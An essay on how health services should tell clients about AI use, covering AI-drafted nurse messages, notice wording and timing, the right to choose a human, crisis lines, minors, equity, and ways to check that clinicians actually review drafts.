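Clients' comfort is a poor guide to how much a health service should tell them. In the scribe study that HTN describes, 74.9% of patients were comfortable with the technology, and 81.6% were comfortable once they had some basic information about it. The figure fell to 55.3% when the researchers explained the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. A clinic that wanted its clients to be as comfortable as possible would give only the basic information and leave out the details that made patients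 less comfortable. The study had only 103 patients, and those details were largely about privacy, but clinics would be just as tempted to leave out details about AI-drafted messages.

A better way to choose a notice is to show it to clients and ask them who wrote the first draft and what the practitioner did. Clients might answer correctly after reading a notice like "AI drafted this message. Nurse Kim read what you wrote, checked the draft and decided to send it." A clinic should use that wording only when it is true. The software could compare the draft with the final message and offer a different notice if the nurse had rewritten most of it.

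Clients are also likely to care what the human did. In a survey of 275 Australians, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026), 88% would be more comfortable with AI-written summaries of their appointments if their doctor reviewed them first. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about documents for clinical trials, found that people trusted humans working alone most and AI working without humans least. However, the joint label that Reis and colleagues tested suggests that mentioning the doctor may not restore the lost warmth. The better reason to describe the nurse's part is that omitting it from the notice would mislead clients into underestimating the human role.

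### One notice or many, and when

A clinic can tell clients once, in a general notice, that it uses AI drafts, or it can mark each message that began as one. A general notice avoids notice fatigue, and it can prevent deception if clients take it in. One person whom Stein and colleagues interviewed thought that "one disclosure is fine per setting".

A general notice casts doubt on every message, including those a nurse writes herself. Specific notices avoid this, as long as the clinic marks AI drafts reliably.

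Duke's researchers mention a third policy, letting each client decide how much to hear, which they call ethically reasonable but hard to carry out. It may be easier than they think for messages, because software like San Diego's already records when a clinician starts from a draft. A setting in the portal could show or hide that fact. Clients' preferences differ, as the prostate cancer interviews showed.

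Timing matters more for personal messages than for practical ones. Participants in Stein and colleagues' study wanted to hear about AI early, before any moment of stress, and from their clinician. If a widow learns about the AI drafting from a line under a condolence message, she has to absorb that news along with the sympathy. Telling her only afterwards is worse, because she may already have reread the message and shared it with her sister. Telling her when she registers avoids both problems. But she may have registered six years ago and forgotten, so the clinic would need to repeat the notice from time to time.

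A health service needn't tell each client about very minor help from AI. Koliou and colleagues suggest this exception for routine grammar corrections to text that a clinician has approved, as long as the service is open about the practice in general.

### What the four arguments would require

The arguments from deception, consent, authenticity and welfare lead to different duties, and a notice can satisfy only some of them. The table applies to clients who don't yet expect the AI.

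| Level | Deception | Consent | Authenticity | Welfare | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paperwork | Answer truthfully if asked | Permission to record and share data | Nothing | Nothing | A general notice, and permission for recording |
| 2. Decision support | Don't pass off the AI's judgment as one's own | Tell the client if AI largely makes the decision | Little | The practitioner still listens | A general notice for ordinary use |
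| 3. Signed drafts | Make sure clients know about drafts, above all in personal messages | Tell therapy clients if AI regularly supplies the words | Comforting words come from the practitioner's own thoughts | The practitioner reads the client's message and decides how to answer | Tell clients, and really review the drafts |
| 4. Live suggestions | Tell the client before the conversation | Agreement beforehand, at least in therapy | The replies come from the practitioner's own thinking | The practitioner pays attention throughout | No hidden use |
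| 5. AI replying alone | Remove the human name | Agreement to software in place of a practitioner | Impossible under a human name | Human attention for those who want it | Never under a human name |

The welfare column is based on the assumption that human attention is good for clients in itself. Someone who thinks only experiences matter would leave most of it blank and object to hidden AI only if it made clients feel worse sooner or later.

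The arguments lead to the most similar conclusions at the two ends of the scale, but they differ at level 3. A clinic can address concerns about deception and consent there by telling clients about the drafts. Concerns about authenticity and welfare also require action from the practitioner, such as a nurse reading the client's news, which no disclosure under a message can replace.

### The right to choose a human

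A client who hears about AI may want to refuse it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* proposes that clinicians respect a refusal, without unjustified delay or worse care, when there is a clinically reasonable alternative. How much a service must do to meet this standard depends on the level of AI involvement.

Writing a reply without an AI draft takes staff very little extra time. At San Diego, Longhurst expected the tool to save time, but clinicians still took about 30 seconds per message. At NYU Langone, replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds and those written from scratch took 355, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The two hospitals evidently measured different things, and clinicians may have used drafts for the easier messages. Even so, a difference of 24 seconds can't justify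 making a client wait days longer because she wants her nurse's own words. A note in her record could remind staff to start with a blank message.

The choice is much harder when software replies alone. If a client can talk to AI tonight or to a counsellor in nine weeks, the service hasn't really offered her a human. It may not be at fault, since it may have no more counsellors, but it should tell her the actual wait and shouldn't say she preferred AI if she chose it because she couldn't wait. A form that only lets her accept AI or go elsewhere is no better, as Spector-Bagdady and London say of consent forms that clients must sign to be treated at all.

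Refusing AI can also make a client's treatment less effective. Stein and colleagues imagine a chatbot, overseen by a psychotherapist, that is proven to make therapy for major depression more effective. A client who refuses it may recover more slowly. Stein and colleagues would let her refuse after a proper discussion of that risk. A service that presented the chatbot and ordinary therapy as equally good would respect her wish for a human but withhold information she needed.

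Whether clients choose AI support may also affect how well it works. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports as its main result what its title states. If that is right, a service that gives AI to clients who asked for a person can't count on the benefits that willing users report.

### Crisis, children and direct questions

The advice to tell clients early fails on a crisis line, where the first message may come from someone who is suicidal and a long notice could drive them away. A service that uses AI to suggest replies could put one sentence in its automatic greeting, such as "A trained counsellor reads and answers every message, with some wording suggested by AI." Or it could use AI only for the notes afterwards. Unless there is good evidence that suggestions help clients in crisis, the second option seems wiser, because the counsellor can then say truthfully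 that no AI is writing her replies.

A service that treats children has to decide whom to tell. A parent can agree on behalf of a five-year-old, who wouldn't understand a notice. But a 15-year-old who texts the nurse herself won't learn anything from a form given to her parent. She needs her own notice, in wording tested with someone her age.

The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* describes similar concerns about companion chatbots. Commenting on a California law meant to protect minors who use them, Glenn Cohen and Julian De Freitas say that disclosure and safeguards should rest on evidence rather than "optics or box checking". A teenager who thinks her nurse is writing to her, when the messages come from an AI, has even less chance of protecting herself than one who uses an openly artificial chatbot.

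Staff also need to know what to say when a client asks. Physicians Practice (2026) gives doctors a script for AI scribes. In it, the doctor says the tool doesn't replace him and offers to explain it or turn it off at any time. A nurse who had used a draft could say, "Yes, software wrote the first version. I read your message and decided what to send. I can write to you without it if you'd prefer." A helpline counsellor could say that she is a person and is reading everything, and that software suggests some of her wording.

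These answers work only if the service makes them true. The counsellor must be allowed to switch the suggestions off, and the receptionist who takes a client's call must be able to look up whether a message began as a software draft. If software is replying alone, a client who asks should be told that it is software and how to reach a person.

### Who gets a person?

AI is cheap, so a service may come to offer it mainly to people who can't afford anything else. The usual defence is that AI is better than nothing. In Zhou and colleagues' survey of Australians, 68.4% would rather have an AI summary than no summary, and 79.6% thought AI could make health care more accessible in rural or remote areas. But about three-quarters of them lived in cities, so most weren't speaking about their own access.

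The defence that AI care is better than nothing is sound when the client would otherwise get no care. A man who lives four hours from the nearest therapist loses nothing by using an AI one that is openly offered as AI, and he may gain a great deal. The defence is weaker when the organisation offering the AI also decides what the alternative will be. If a clinic cuts its counsellors and then offers AI to the clients they used to see, the clinic itself created the lack of care that makes its offer look generous.

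AI could also make care fairer, depending on who gets the clinician time it frees. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* discusses Consent-GPT, an AI system that would explain procedures to patients and obtain their consent. Clinicians could then spend longer with patients who specifically need a human conversation, although patients with no human option might feel that their views didn't count. If the freed time goes to people who are frightened or confused, poorer clients might get more human attention than they do now, but they will get less if it goes to clients with better insurance.

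A right to opt out can be unfair too. Confident clients who read English easily will find the setting and use it, while others get AI by default and are then counted as satisfied with it. A service can reduce this unfairness by offering the choice aloud, in the client's language, and by giving clients time with a person according to need instead of waiting for them to ask.

### What should stay human, and what to measure

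Some people would keep certain tasks for humans even if clients knew about the AI. The advisory council members in New Jersey rejected letting AI decide treatment alone, giving the idea 1.38 out of 5, their lowest score on the survey. Therapists in 25 countries and the American students who had been in counselling wanted AI kept out of the therapeutic conversation, and Illinois law now largely requires this. Apologies and words of comfort between partners would also be kept for humans under Battisti's account of authenticity.

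Such limits could deprive people of help they knowingly choose. A client who finds it easier to confide in software, for example, has good reason to resent a ban on AI therapy. But a clinic that asks its staff to write their own condolences takes away nothing that a client has chosen. The widow gets a slightly less polished message, and the nurse spends an extra minute or two writing it. The clinic could show staff a blank box whenever a client reports a death, and still let them ask AI for help with English or spelling. It would then never need to put a notice about software under a message of sympathy.

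A service that drafts messages with AI needs to know whether anyone reads the drafts before sending them. One measure is how often staff use the drafts, which was 19.4% of the time at NYU Langone. Another is edit distance, which is roughly the number of changes between the draft and the message sent. Guo and colleagues found that this measure is commonly used. Neither measure is enough, because a clinician can fix a comma in a draft and send it without thinking about the advice.

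Whether staff catch errors is a better test of their attention. MHAOnline describes a 2024 study in which 7% of 156 AI drafts could have caused severe harm if a doctor had sent them unedited, and one could have caused a death. Doctors who worked from drafts also wrote replies that resembled the drafts in content, so they may have adopted the AI's assessment instead of making their own. Drafts have improved since then, so errors are rarer and easier to miss. A service could put deliberate mistakes into practice drafts that are never sent to clients and count how many its staff catch.

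The service should also ask a sample of clients who they think wrote their last message, to check whether they understood the notice about AI. It should record how long clients wait after choosing a human, and compare the waits by income, language and type of insurance. It should also check whether nurses give the time they save to clients. Satisfaction scores are less useful here than they look, because a service can raise them by hiding the AI.
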